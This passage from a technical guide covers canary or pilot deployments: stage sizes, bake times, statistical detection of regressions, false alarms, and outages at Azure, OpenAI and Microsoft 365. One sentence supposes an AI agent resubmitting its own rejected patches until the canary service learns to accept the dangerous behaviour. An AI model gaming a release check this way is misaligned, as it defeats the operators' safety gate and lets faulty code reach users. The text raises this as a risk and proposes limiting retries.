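| Adapts to the data needed | 54 hours | 14% | 60 hours |
| Adapts to the risk of loss | 44 hours | 12% | 52 hours |

Doubling the second stage from 5% to 10% revealed the fault six hours sooner, but almost doubled the share of releases that did too much harm. The risk-based method was the fastest and was no more harmful than the slower fixed schedule. Its advantage may not carry over to other services, since the ranking of the methods can change with the settings. Zhao and colleagues still recommend starting with a fixed schedule, because it is easy to build and gives engineers more control.

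A small service may be unable to start a pilot at 1% of traffic, because a single running copy of its program handles more than that. CloudKitchens describes a service with 18 running copies. Adding one for the pilot and one for the control makes 20, so the pilot receives 5% of the traffic. In a service that starts with two copies, the pilot receives 25%. The company's earlier method, which updated one of three regions and waited an hour, exposed 33% of traffic to the change.

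CloudKitchens solved this by setting each group's share of requests in the load balancer, the software that divides requests among machines, so a pilot machine can receive less traffic than the others. In the company's example of 1,000 orders a minute, a bad release receiving 5% of traffic could affect 150 customers in the three minutes before rollback, compared with 30 at 1%.

The smaller share makes the pilot slower. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one order in 100, the pilot needs 300 orders, which takes 6 minutes at 5% and 30 minutes at 1%. Either way, about three of those orders fail on average. A smaller pilot therefore reduces the damage from severe faults, where many orders fail during the rollback, but does little for rare ones.

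CloudKitchens says its pilots blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. That was 82% more than in the second quarter, while the number of piloted releases grew by 28%. Finer traffic shares were one of several system improvements that the company credits for the increase.

### How long each stage should run

Each stage needs to last long enough, as well as receive enough traffic. A stage that runs only at night could miss faults that appear only under heavy load, even if it serves millions of requests. Customers may also use a service differently at the weekend. One full day is a reasonable minimum for an important change, and the release should include a full week at some point.

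It is safer to start a stage in a quiet hour and keep it running through the peak than to start it at the peak. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a deployment in Sweden on 29 September 2026 that emptied a service's caches during peak hours. Because of two further defects in how the service used its caches, requests to the system behind it rose to about 20 times their normal level, and customers of Azure's AI services had errors and delays for almost six hours.

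Running a pilot on more machines can't always replace running it for longer, as memory leaks show. Suppose the connection patch fails to release 4 kilobytes of memory after each request. A machine that handles 100,000 requests a day loses 400 megabytes a day, so one with 2 gigabytes to spare runs out after five days. Widening the pilot from 100 machines to 5,000 doesn't make the crash happen sooner, because each machine leaks at the same rate. A health check on memory growth could reveal the leak on the first day, so such checks are worth writing.

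Slow work needs a longer pilot. If a system converts videos and each one takes six hours, Google's advice implies a pilot of at least six hours, so that the new version finishes at least one. The period that a health check measures must also fit within the stage. If a pilot lasts 30 minutes but its health check counts errors over the past hour, errors from before the release can make a harmless change fail the check.

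The waiting period after an update should start only when the updated machine is ready to work. Another Azure incident, on 30 September 2026, involved network gateways that ran in pairs so that one could take over if the other failed. The update system marked the first gateway healthy before it had recovered its settings, then restarted the second. For a while neither could route traffic, and some customers lost their connections. A wait between the two restarts would have helped only if it had begun after the first gateway recovered.

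A team needn't wait for the end of a stage to act on a failed check. CloudKitchens rolls back soon after a check starts failing but requires a longer period of good results before it widens a release.

### The Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025

In October 2025 a staged release at Microsoft passed every health check and then caused a worldwide outage. Azure Front Door is a network of more than 200 sites that receives internet traffic for Microsoft's customers and many of Microsoft's own services. When a customer changes a setting, such as where to send visitors, the new configuration must reach every site.

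On 29 October, a customer's sequence of valid changes passed through two versions of Microsoft's management software, and the combination produced configuration data that the servers could not handle safely. Microsoft's review, which a customer reposted in Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025), gives the times.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | The configuration change enters the system |
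| 15:36 | The pre-production stage receives it and stays healthy |
| 15:39 | Most sites around the world have it |
| 15:41 | Servers begin to crash, starting in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks further configuration changes |
| 15:45 | The crashes have spread to sites worldwide |

The crash came after the health checks had passed. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that each server loaded the new configuration and reported that it was ready. The server then cleared the old configuration from memory in the background, and a latent defect in that step crashed it. The crash took about five minutes to appear, but the release system waited about one minute between stages.

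If the pre-production stage had lasted ten minutes, the crash would almost certainly have stopped the release there. But Microsoft aimed to deliver customer settings worldwide within 5 to 10 minutes, which it describes as the industry norm, and a ten-minute first stage would have taken all of that time.

Because the release appeared successful, the system also saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy, the one it would normally use for a rollback. Engineers therefore had to remove the faulty settings by hand, and they began sending out the corrected version at 17:40. The servers then had to reload every customer's settings, and the service did not fully recover until 00:05, more than eight hours after the first crashes. Operators should therefore keep at least one older copy until the bake time has covered the slowest failures they expect.

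Microsoft's bake times, the waits between rollout stages, did not match how quickly faults appeared. Its software updates take two to three weeks to reach all sites. Security data, such as lists of malicious addresses, waits more than 12 hours between stages, although Tiwari and colleagues say that Microsoft can validate it immediately. Customer settings, whose effects depend on the order of earlier changes, waited about a minute. The schedule seems to have depended on how urgently people wanted each kind of change.

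After the outage, Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits, so a customer's change took longer to reach the whole network, about 45 minutes. It also removed the background step, so a server finishes all its work on a configuration before it reports success. Tiwari and colleagues say incompatible data now causes a visible failure within 10 seconds. Removing the background step is the better repair, because even a short bake time can now reveal such a failure.

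Each server now also has a separate process that loads new configurations first and handles no customer traffic. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 drill in which a deliberately faulty configuration crashed that process. The system halted the update within about five seconds, without affecting customers. By March 2026 Microsoft had cut the delivery time to about 20 minutes.

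### Fifty changes a day

Long pilots are hard to arrange when changes arrive faster than pilots finish, which is increasingly likely when AI writes the code. Suppose the team behind the invented service makes 50 changes a day and pilots each one for three days. It then has 150 pilots running at once. If each pilot needs its own 100 machines, the team needs 15,000 machines, but the service has only 10,000.

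Google strongly advises running only one pilot at a time, because overlapping pilots can contaminate one another's results and make an emergency harder to understand. Uber's system runs many at once. Zhao and colleagues give each feature its own randomly chosen groups, so the effects of other features should be spread about equally across its pilot and control groups. Google's advice suits separate releases, which are difficult to overlap because a machine normally runs one version of a program at a time. Uber's approach suits feature flags, which don't have that limit.

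Random overlap still does little to test combinations of changes. If two changes are each on 1% of the machines, on average only one machine in 10,000 has both. If the changes are harmful only in combination, the operator will probably not find out until a later stage.

The alternative is to pilot several changes together in one release. If each change has a 2% chance of being bad, a batch of 20 contains at least one bad change with probability 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

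| Changes in a batch | Three-day pilots running at once | Chance that a batch contains a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 2% |
| 5 | 30 | 10% |
| 20 | 7 or 8 | 33% |
| 50 | 3 | 64% |
| 150 | 1 | 95% |

If the team followed Google's advice and kept three-day pilots, it would need batches of 150, and almost every batch would fail. Google acknowledges that a team releasing 20 times a day needs much shorter pilots.

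When a batch of 20 fails, usually one change is at fault and it holds up the other 19. The operator can find it in up to five rounds by piloting half the batch, then half of whichever part fails, and so on. Five rounds may take an hour if the fault appears within minutes, but they take about two weeks if it appears only on the third day, and by then the team will have written 700 more changes. Reading the code may be quicker, but it takes longer when a model wrote all 20 changes and nobody knows them well.

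A better plan is to pilot each change alone for an hour, then pilot the changes that pass together in batches for three days. With fifty one-hour pilots a day, about two run at any moment. In an hour, a 1% pilot handles about 417,000 requests, which is enough for a 95% chance of encountering any fault that affects more than one request in 140,000. If the short pilots catch three-quarters of the bad changes, about 0.5% of the remaining changes are bad, and the chance that a batch of 20 contains a bad change falls from 33% to about 10%.

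Changes with a large blast radius should not be batched. For the rest, it helps to put each change behind its own feature flag, so that the operator can find the one that caused a batch to fail by turning flags off. Two changes to the same component should go into different batches, since their effects would be hardest to separate.

Any pause in releases makes the queue longer, and clearing it too fast is dangerous. Before the gateway incident of 30 September 2026, Microsoft had paused a group of operating-system updates. When the pause expired, many of them resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways overwhelmed a shared system that supplied their settings. If the invented service stopped releasing for a two-week holiday while its models kept writing code, 700 changes would build up. They should go out at the usual rate, with security fixes first.

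## Judging whether the pilot group is doing worse

The pilot and control groups' metrics usually differ even when the change is harmless, so the operator has to decide whether a difference is more than chance and whether the change caused it. Stricter health checks let fewer bad changes through but raise more false alarms.

### What to measure

Failed requests and slow answers are the best starting point, because users notice both. Google advises ranking measurements by how well they reflect problems users would notice, then using only the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. Each needs a definition of acceptable behaviour, which someone has to revise as the service changes. Davidovič and Beyer found good measurements "surprisingly rare". A good one stays steady while the service is healthy and changes drastically when it isn't.

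The list should include crashes for any change, but higher resource use isn't always a problem. The connection patch might use 10% more processor time without harming anyone, and engineers will soon ignore a check that fails for that reason. Memory growth is still worth checking because it can be a sign of a slow leak. Resource measurements should cover only the changed program. A machine's total processor use includes whatever else is running on it, so Google prefers to measure the processor time that the program spends answering requests.

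Business outcomes can reveal faults that technical measurements miss. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix counts successful play starts. The viewer's device reports one whenever a film or programme begins after someone presses play. If a bug stops the play button from working, the servers may receive fewer requests and record no errors, but play starts will fall.

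CloudKitchens follows whole orders through its services for a similar reason. If an engineer accidentally deletes an endpoint (the address where a program accepts one kind of request), the pilot group stops producing measurements for it. A check can then no longer compare the two groups on that endpoint, but tracking whole orders still reveals that some are missing. For a model update, the operator also needs to measure answer quality.

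### Why a control group usually beats a fixed limit

Suppose the example service's error rate is 0.05% at night and 0.2% at the Monday peak. A fixed limit of 0.3% avoids false alarms on Mondays, but at night a bad patch could raise the rate fivefold, to 0.25%, without reaching the limit. Comparing the pilot group with a control group at 0.05% would make the increase obvious.

Meta uses both fixed limits and limits based on comparing the pilot group with another group. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparisons work better for faults that develop slowly or depend on traffic, because daily and weekly cycles affect both groups. The paper finds fixed limits useful for large faults in measurements that are normally stable.

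Comparisons are also unreliable when the normal value is close to zero. If the control group has one crash and the pilot group has two, crashes have doubled, but the extra crash could easily be chance. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge this weakness in Google's system, which uses relative differences. An operator can require a minimum number of extra crashes as well as a minimum percentage increase before judging the pilot group to be doing worse.

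A bad change can make the pilot group look better than the control group. CloudKitchens has had outages in which the new version changed a data format and machines still running the old version failed because they couldn't read it, so the pilot group had the lower error rate. A check that only detects harm in the pilot group would pass such a release. An unexpectedly large improvement should therefore also pause the release until someone can explain it.

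### Restarts and cold caches

Installing a new version usually means restarting the program, and a restart changes its behaviour for a while. Suppose a machine answers in 10 milliseconds when the answer is in its cache and in 100 milliseconds when it isn't. A machine that has run for a week finds 90% of its answers in the cache and averages 19 milliseconds. One that has just restarted finds only 50% there and averages 55 milliseconds. The connection patch would appear to make the service almost three times slower, even if it had no effect.

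A restart can also hide a fault. It frees any memory that the old program has leaked, so a patched machine may look healthier than the unpatched ones for several days.

CloudKitchens avoids both problems by starting new control machines alongside the pilot machines. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the manual for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, also recommends this, and recommends sending both groups the same amount and type of traffic. Google and Netflix developed Kayenta, the program that judges pilots for Spinnaker. Kaul and Phillips's *Introducing Kayenta* describes a typical arrangement with three newly started copies of the service in each group. With groups that small, one copy on an overloaded machine can distort a third of its group's data, so a large service should use more copies.

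Some operators instead ignore measurements from the warm-up period, the first few minutes after startup. This takes fewer resources but hides faults that occur only at startup. A freshly started control group lets the operator compare its startup directly with the pilot group's.

### Meeting a fault and noticing it

An operator may be unable to tell that a pilot has encountered a fault. Suppose that 0.1% of requests to the hypothetical service normally fail. The 1% pilot handles 10 million requests a day, so about 10,000 of them fail. If errors are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 100, the square root of 10 million × 0.001 × 0.999. A count between 9,800 and 10,200 is therefore unremarkable.

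A one-in-a-million fault adds only about 10 errors to that count, and nobody could distinguish 10,010 errors from an ordinary day.

A fault has to be far more common to be noticed in the total number of errors. If the control group is the same size, the difference between the two daily counts has a standard deviation of about 141. If the operator accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and wants a 95% chance of noticing the fault, the fault must add about four standard deviations, or 560 errors a day, which is one request in 18,000. The table compares the two waiting times for a 1% pilot.

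| Fault occurs in one request in | Time for a 95% chance that it occurs | Time for a 95% chance of noticing it in the error total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 8 hours |
| 100,000 | 43 minutes | 32 days |
| 1 million | 7 hours | 9 years |

The last column grows so quickly because the extra errors increase in proportion to traffic, while the random variation increases with the square root of traffic. Detecting a fault that is 10 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as much traffic.

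Real errors often come in bursts, which makes a fault even harder to detect. If each brief database problem fails 100 requests at once, the 10,000 daily errors come from only about 100 separate events. The standard deviation of the daily count then rises to about 1,000, so a fault would have to be about 10 times as common to stand out.

The 10 errors are much easier to detect if they have a new signature. An error's signature is its type and where in the code it arose. Suppose the connection patch produces 10 "connection already closed" errors, which the service has never logged before, and the control group produces none. If the patch made no difference, each error would be equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance that all 10 fell in the pilot group would be 1 in 1,024. Fisher's exact test makes this kind of calculation. CloudKitchens added it to its system because it performed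 much better on small amounts of data than the company's previous test.

The operator should therefore count errors by signature as well as in total. Counting by signature creates false alarms, because a patch that only rewords an error message also creates a new signature. Large AI-written patches may reword messages often. If an old signature disappears when the new one appears, and the new one occurs about as often as the old one did, the patch has probably only reworded the message.

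### Looking at the results more than once

An ordinary statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups behave the same. An operator who stops a release when the p-value is below 0.05 will stop about 5% of harmless releases if they test each release only once.

Operators usually check the results more than once, because they want to stop a bad release early. Each extra check is another opportunity for the p-value to fall below 0.05 by chance, and the operator stops the first time it does. Statisticians call this peeking. Lindon and colleagues saw developers at Netflix do it with tests designed to be used only once.

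They measured the effect in 100 simulated pilots in which both groups followed the same distribution, so every alarm was false. They ran each test at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm in 64 of the 100 pilots, and the Mann–Whitney test in 57. Few operators check after every observation, but those watching a dashboard that refreshes every minute come fairly close.

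A sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the data. Netflix's version compares whole distributions, because an average can hide harm to a minority of users. One of its measurements is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The average delay may not show an extra second for people on slow connections, which matters more to them because they already wait a long time.

Let F_a(x) be the share of plays in the control group that start within x milliseconds, and let F_b(x) be the same share in the pilot group. The hypotheses are:

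H₀: F_b(x) ≥ F_a(x) for every x

H₁: F_b(x) < F_a(x) for some x

Under the null hypothesis H₀, the pilot group has at least as many plays starting within any given time x as the control group. Under the alternative H₁, it has fewer for at least one x. When a change in either direction would be suspicious, Netflix instead tests whether the two groups' distributions, F_a and F_b, are equal everywhere.

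If H₀ is true, the sequential p-value p_n after n observations satisfies:

P(p_n ≤ α for some n) ≤ α

With α at 0.01, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the operator checks the results. The sequential test raised no false alarms in the 100 simulated pilots.

The test works by drawing a band around each group's observed distribution, wide enough to contain the true distribution at every moment of the pilot with high probability. It raises an alarm when the two bands separate anywhere. The half-width of a band after n observations, from work by the statisticians Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas, is:

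ε_n(α) = 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

Each group's band uses half of the permitted α. With 10,000 observations per group and an overall α of 0.01, the band extends 3.0 percentage points either way, compared with 1.7 for the equivalent band for a single look. The sequential test therefore needs about three times as much data for the same precision, which is a reasonable tradeoff for being able to stop at any moment.

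A harmless release would never trigger this alarm, so the pilot also needs a rule for ending when no harm is found. Lindon and colleagues let the developer choose a tolerance and end the test once the bands show that any difference between the groups is smaller than that. For a tolerance of one percentage point, the formula shows that the test needs at most about 1.5 million observations per group. The invented service's 1% pilot collects that many in under four hours.

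In one Netflix pilot, the test detected longer play delays after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another pilot, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the fall in play starts after 11.08 seconds. It compared the gaps between successive play starts, which were longer in the pilot group. Netflix's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

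The developers chose to present these two successes, which come from a service where events arrive very quickly. Lindon and colleagues say the test takes longer on rarely used devices, where viewing habits may also change during the pilot and break one of the test's assumptions. The guarantee covers only false alarms due to chance. A cold cache causes a real difference in play delay, which a sequential test will detect sooner.

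### Turning many checks into one verdict

Each check adds a chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent checks each fail 1% of harmless releases, and any failure stops a release, the operator will stop about 18% of harmless releases (1 − 0.99^20). Repeating the 20 checks at four stages raises this to about 55%. Checks on related measurements tend to fail together, which lowers the total somewhat. Reducing each check's false-alarm rate to 0.05% would keep the total for one stage at about 1%, but the checks would then miss more real faults.

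Google's Canary Analysis Service returns PASS, FAIL or NONE, where NONE means the evaluation was inconclusive. One failed check fails the whole evaluation. The service gives no confidence score, so that each release tool doesn't have to invent its own rule for interpreting one.

The service limits false alarms by learning which differences between groups are normal. When a team hasn't chosen a statistical test, the service may run dozens with different tolerances and record how often each one fails in similar releases. If a measurement regularly differs by more than 1% between healthy groups, the service learns to ignore failures of the test with a 1% tolerance but still acts when a test with a 10% tolerance fails.

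If somebody keeps retrying a bad release, the service can eventually learn to treat the dangerous behaviour as normal and stop flagging it. Davidovič and Beyer expect people to retry less as they come to trust the service, but an AI agent that could resubmit its own patches might retry very quickly. The operator should limit retries and exclude them from the data the service learns from.

Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes Kayenta's default procedure, which takes an average instead. Kayenta applies the Mann–Whitney test to each measurement to check whether one group's values tend to rank above the other's. It flags a measurement only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies outside a band around zero and the change exceeds a limit set by the operator. Each set of measurements is scored by the percentage that passed, and the final score is a weighted average of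 these scores. Spinnaker suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and failing any release that scores below 75.

Suppose all 20 checks are in one group. If one fails, the score is exactly 95 and the release passes, but a second failure lowers the score to 90 and the release is rejected. The chance that two or more of the 20 fail on a harmless release is about 1.7%, compared with 18% under Google's rule. But if the one failed check measures the share of failed requests, Kayenta would pass a release that is plainly broken. Spinnaker therefore recommends marking such measurements as critical, so that a serious failure in any of them sets the score to zero.

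Noisy data can also let a bad release through. In one of Spinnaker's examples, answers become 23% slower, exceeding the 20% limit, but the release passes because the confidence interval is too wide. The operator should treat this as a lack of evidence and run the pilot for longer. Missing data needs similar care because Kayenta normally leaves measurements without data out of the score. Kayenta fails the release if at least half of the measurements have no data, and the operator can also make specific measurements compulsory.

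CloudKitchens began with a rule like Google's, but unreliable checks caused many unnecessary rollbacks. It now divides checks into three tiers. A failed "critical" check rolls the release back immediately, a "warn" check alerts an engineer, and a "debug" check only records the result. The company can test a new check's reliability in the lower tiers before letting it stop a release. This seems better than averaging, because adding more checks doesn't dilute the effect of a reliable one.

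### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate pilot produces mostly false alarms if bad changes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are bad, and the pilot catches 80% of the bad changes and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. It then stops 16 bad changes and 49 good ones, so only about a quarter of its 65 alarms are correct.

| | 1,000 changes | 2,000 changes | 2,000 changes, with only 1% of good ones stopped |
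|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad changes caught | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Bad changes missed | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Good changes stopped | 49 | 98 | 20 |
| Total alarms | 65 | 130 | 52 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 25% | 25% | 62% |

If AI doubles the number of changes and everything else stays the same, alarms and misses double. To keep misses at four, the pilot would have to catch 90% of bad changes instead of 80%.

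The result could be much worse if the engineers can't keep up. Suppose they have time to investigate only 65 alarms and release the other 65 changes without investigation because most alarms are false. About 16 of those changes will be bad, bringing the total number of bad changes that reach all users to 24, six times as many as before the doubling. Leaving the 65 changes blocked is safer, but it holds up about 49 good ones. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents at Google in which people disregarded a failed check and released a broken version.

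Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave the engineers with fewer alarms than they had originally, even with twice as many changes. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft's system reached 94.9% precision, the share of alarms that are real, and 99.8% recall, the share of bad releases caught. Those figures are for releases to the control plane, the software that manages Microsoft's cloud. If 2% of changes were bad, as in the invented service, a system with the same precision and recall would wrongly stop only about one good change in 900.

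An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate with A-A tests, in which both groups run the same version, so every alarm is false. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) recommends these tests, along with trials of a version known to be bad. By the rule of three, about 300 A-A tests without an alarm would show that the rate is probably below 1%. Running the tests on stored measurements is much faster than waiting for 300 pilots, but if the groups measured were never restarted, the tests will miss false alarms caused by cold caches.

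The catch rate is harder to estimate. Faults inserted on purpose are probably easier to detect than real ones, and a fault that gets through the pilot may go unnoticed for months. CloudKitchens has people label a random sample of past releases as correctly stopped, wrongly stopped or wrongly passed, and a language model labels the rest. The model's labels need checking, especially if a similar model wrote the code.

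### Meta's Service Health Checker

KL and colleagues describe Meta's Service Health Checker, which every code and configuration change that enters production has to pass. Each check has three parts.

The query specifies what to measure, such as the share of failed requests, but not which machines to measure. The release system fills in the pilot and control groups when the check runs, so the check's author doesn't need to know how the release will proceed, and the same check works for a 1% pilot and for a whole region.

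The threshold determines whether the measurements pass or fail. It can be a fixed limit, a comparison with the control group, or both. Whoever sets the threshold can allow a certain fraction of the data points to fall outside the limit, and can specify what happens when there are no data.

The third part is a rule that sets which phases the check runs in. A check on a rare event might skip the smallest phase, where it would have too little data to be reliable. In the invented service, the operator could start checking payment failures at the 5% phase.

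Meta's main difficulty was false alarms, which came from thresholds that were too tight, groups that were too small, and unstable services that the team didn't control. Engineers stopped investigating checks that failed often. Checks also became less accurate because they stayed the same while the services changed. Faster releases of AI-written code would presumably make this happen sooner.

Meta now compares each verdict with what happened afterwards. For example, if a team releases the same change again after a rollback, that suggests a false alarm, though the team may just be impatient. The system uses such signs to estimate each check's precision and recall, and shows owners which of their checks are performing badly.

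Before changing a check, its owner can run the new version on 30 days of past measurements, recorded every minute. The period includes ordinary days and known incidents, so the owner can count the real faults the new version would have caught and the false alarms it would have raised. In the invented service, an engineer could find that raising the error limit removes nine false alarms but misses one real fault, and then decide whether to make the change. This replay can't show how the check would handle a kind of fault that didn't occur in those 30 days.

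Most owners never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults helped more than improving any individual check. KL and colleagues also say that documentation, a chat channel and office hours fixed more poor checks than several quarters of work on dashboards.

Over one year, Meta's false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues don't define this rate. It could be the share of good releases that a check wrongly stopped, or the share of failed checks that were false alarms. In the example of 1,000 changes, the first figure is 5% and the second is 75%.

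The validation points to the second definition. Two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only 0.5% too low. Sampling failures lets you estimate what share of them were false, but not what share of good releases failed. Yet if only 12.1% of failures were false at the start, almost nine in ten were already real. It is then hard to see why engineers had stopped investigating them, unless a minority of very noisy checks caused most of the false failures.

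KL and colleagues also don't report how many real faults the checks caught before and after the improvement. The fall from 12.1% to 2.7% doesn't by itself show that the checks became better at telling good releases from bad ones, because loosening every threshold would also have reduced false alarms. The replay tool makes that explanation less likely, since it shows owners the faults that looser thresholds would miss.

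### Harm that appears in another service

A change can harm a service that its author doesn't own and may not know about. Meta uses correlations between services in past data to identify each service's critical dependencies. When a team releases a change, the Service Health Checker also runs the checks for those other services.

The operator must then determine whether the pilot caused the trouble. Davidovič and Beyer suggest comparing the back-end machines that serve the pilot group with those that serve the control group, which works only if the two groups use separate machines. In the invented service, everything shares one database, so the operator should tag each query with the version of the program that sent it. The database's records would then show whether the failing queries come from patched machines.

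Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, show how hard it is to trace failures to an experiment without tags. Their system at Meta tests changes before release by replaying recorded requests, and some of the resulting calls reach live services. In one case, the replayed requests triggered a hidden bug in a shared ranking service, and its machines began to crash and restart. Automatic checks detected the crashes quickly, but the crash records identified only the ranking service, so engineers first had to work out which requests came from the experiment.

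The system now uses two kinds of check on these shared services. One stops the experiment if the service's overall health deteriorates, whatever the cause. The other counts only errors from requests that the experiment sent, where the records make that possible. Both skip a warm-up period and require several failures in a row, so that a brief disturbance doesn't stop an experiment. Over three months, the checks cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service.

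Waiting for repeated failures gives a fault more time to do damage. If a check runs once a minute and must fail three times, a fault can continue for up to three minutes before anything stops it. In another of Meta's cases, a single badly formed request could leave a machine unable to work until someone restarted it. A check that runs once a minute can't prevent that, so the receiving service has to reject such requests.

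## Failures that a small pilot does not show

If a small pilot misses a fault because the fault is rare, more requests or more time will eventually reveal it. But some faults can't occur while only 1% of machines have the change. For these faults, p is zero in the formula for the chance of meeting a fault, 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the chance stays at zero however large n becomes.

Many failures that a small pilot does not show are scale-dependent, meaning that they become more likely or more severe with more traffic, more machines, more varied users or longer time in service. Others occur only after a particular event, such as a new setting or the loss of some machines. Both kinds can stay hidden even when the pilot group includes every type of machine and customer, whereas a fault that affects one type of hardware will usually show up once the group includes that hardware.

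### A database with room for 20,000 more queries

Suppose the connection patch tests its open connections by sending the shared database 5 short queries a second from each machine. The database can answer 100,000 queries a second and answers 80,000 at its busiest, so it has room for 20,000 more.

| Stage | Machines with the patch | Extra queries a second | Share of the spare room used | Database response time, compared with before |
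|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 500 | 2.5% | 1.03 times |
| 5% | 500 | 2,500 | 12.5% | 1.14 times |
| 25% | 2,500 | 12,500 | 62.5% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 5,000 | 25,000 | 125% | Grows without limit |

The database runs out of spare capacity when the 4,000th machine gets the patch, as the rollout expands from 25% to 50% of machines. The database then fails for all 10,000 machines, including the 6,000 without the patch.

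The response times come from the textbook formula for a single queue with random arrivals, in which the average time is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. A real database would give different numbers, but its response time would also rise slowly at first and then very steeply. At 1% the database is 3% slower, which nobody would notice, and the control group has the same slowdown. A longer pilot doesn't help, because the 100 machines add the same 500 queries a second every day.

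An operator can predict the failure at 1% by counting the queries each machine sends and multiplying by the number of machines in the full deployment. Here, 5 queries from each of 10,000 machines make 50,000. A health check doesn't make this calculation, because it measures only the errors or delays that have happened so far.

The database's spare capacity also changes from day to day. If the database answers 95,000 queries a second on the busiest Monday of the month, it has room for only 5,000 more, and the patch uses that up once it is running on 1,000 machines. A release that reached 25% on a quiet Saturday would then fail on that Monday, even if it had not been extended to more machines.

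### Costs that grow with the square of the number of machines

The multiplication works for the database because each machine adds the same load whatever the others do. It fails when machines with the change also exchange messages with one another. Suppose the patch made each patched machine send its connection count to every other patched machine once a second. With n patched machines, they would send n × (n − 1) messages a second.

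| Stage | Patched machines | Messages a second | Messages each machine receives a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 5% | 500 | about 250,000 | 499 |
| 25% | 2,500 | about 6.2 million | 2,499 |
| 50% | 5,000 | about 25 million | 4,999 |
| 100% | 10,000 | about 100 million | 9,999 |

An operator who multiplied the 1% figure by 100 would expect 990,000 messages a second from the full release, about a hundredth of the true number. The step from 50% to 100% adds three-quarters of the total load, after four successful stages have given everyone reason to relax. Operators can spot the problem early, because the number of messages grows about 25-fold between the first two stages while the number of machines grows only fivefold.

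### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

A problem of this kind took down ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for more than four hours. OpenAI runs them on Kubernetes, an open-source system that groups machines into clusters and assigns programs to those machines. The Kubernetes control plane keeps track of a cluster and makes these assignments.

According to the company's report, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), engineers released a new telemetry service to collect measurements from the control planes. Its configuration made every machine in a cluster run resource-intensive operations on the control plane, and each operation took more work in a larger cluster. Doubling the number of machines therefore roughly quadrupled the load, because twice as many operations ran and each took about twice as much work. The control planes of most of the large clusters failed.

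OpenAI had tried the change in a test cluster the day before and seen no problems, because the fault affected only clusters above a certain size. Even a month of testing on that cluster could have missed it. If the test cluster had 100 machines and a production cluster had 5,000 (the report gives neither figure), the load in production would have been about 2,500 times as high.

DNS caching also hid the fault in production. Programs look up one another's addresses through DNS, which at OpenAI depended on the control plane. Each machine kept recently used addresses in a cache, so programs could still reach one another after the control plane had failed. Services started to break only when those addresses expired, over the next 20 minutes. The change reached every cluster between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time, and customers first noticed trouble at 3:16. As the caches emptied, the machines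 also sent many more lookups, which added to the load on the control planes.

The rollout's health checks covered the services but not the clusters they ran on. OpenAI had checked the telemetry service's processor and memory use beforehand, but not the load it would put on the control plane. Running the service for an hour on one of the largest clusters would probably have revealed the fault, because the caches would have had time to expire. The fault would not have appeared on a cluster that was too small, however long the test ran.

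### Locks under heavy load

How a change behaves can also depend on how heavily each machine is loaded, whatever the size of the release. A program that uses several processor cores does many things at once, but only one part of it may change certain data at a time. Programmers protect such data with a lock. The part that holds the lock may change the data, and any other part that needs the data has to wait. Lock contention is the queue that builds up when many parts need the lock at the same time.

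In a hypothetical gateway, a set of machines receives users' connections and passes them on to other services. On each machine, every request holds the same lock for 77 microseconds, so the machine can handle at most about 13,000 requests a second (1,000,000 ÷ 77), however many cores it has.

Each core can process 1,500 requests a second, so an older machine with 8 cores can process at most 12,000. Even a load test at full capacity never reaches the lock's limit of 13,000. A newer machine has 32 cores, enough for 48,000 requests a second, but above 13,000, requests arrive faster than the lock becomes free. The queue grows, each waiting request takes up memory, and eventually the machine stops responding. In many programs, the parts waiting for the lock also use processor time because they keep checking whether it is free, and more cores allow more of them to check at once.

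If the newer machines normally receive 10,000 requests a second and fail above 13,000, a staged pilot wouldn't show the failure at any stage. The load balancer sends a patched machine the same traffic as any other, so expanding the pilot from 1% to 100% of machines never raises the load on a single machine above 10,000.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Lock contention took down Microsoft's email service for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. In *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, Kehoe writes that people sent the outage tracker Downdetector more than 7.7 million reports about Microsoft services in 60 hours. Some British hospitals cancelled operations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

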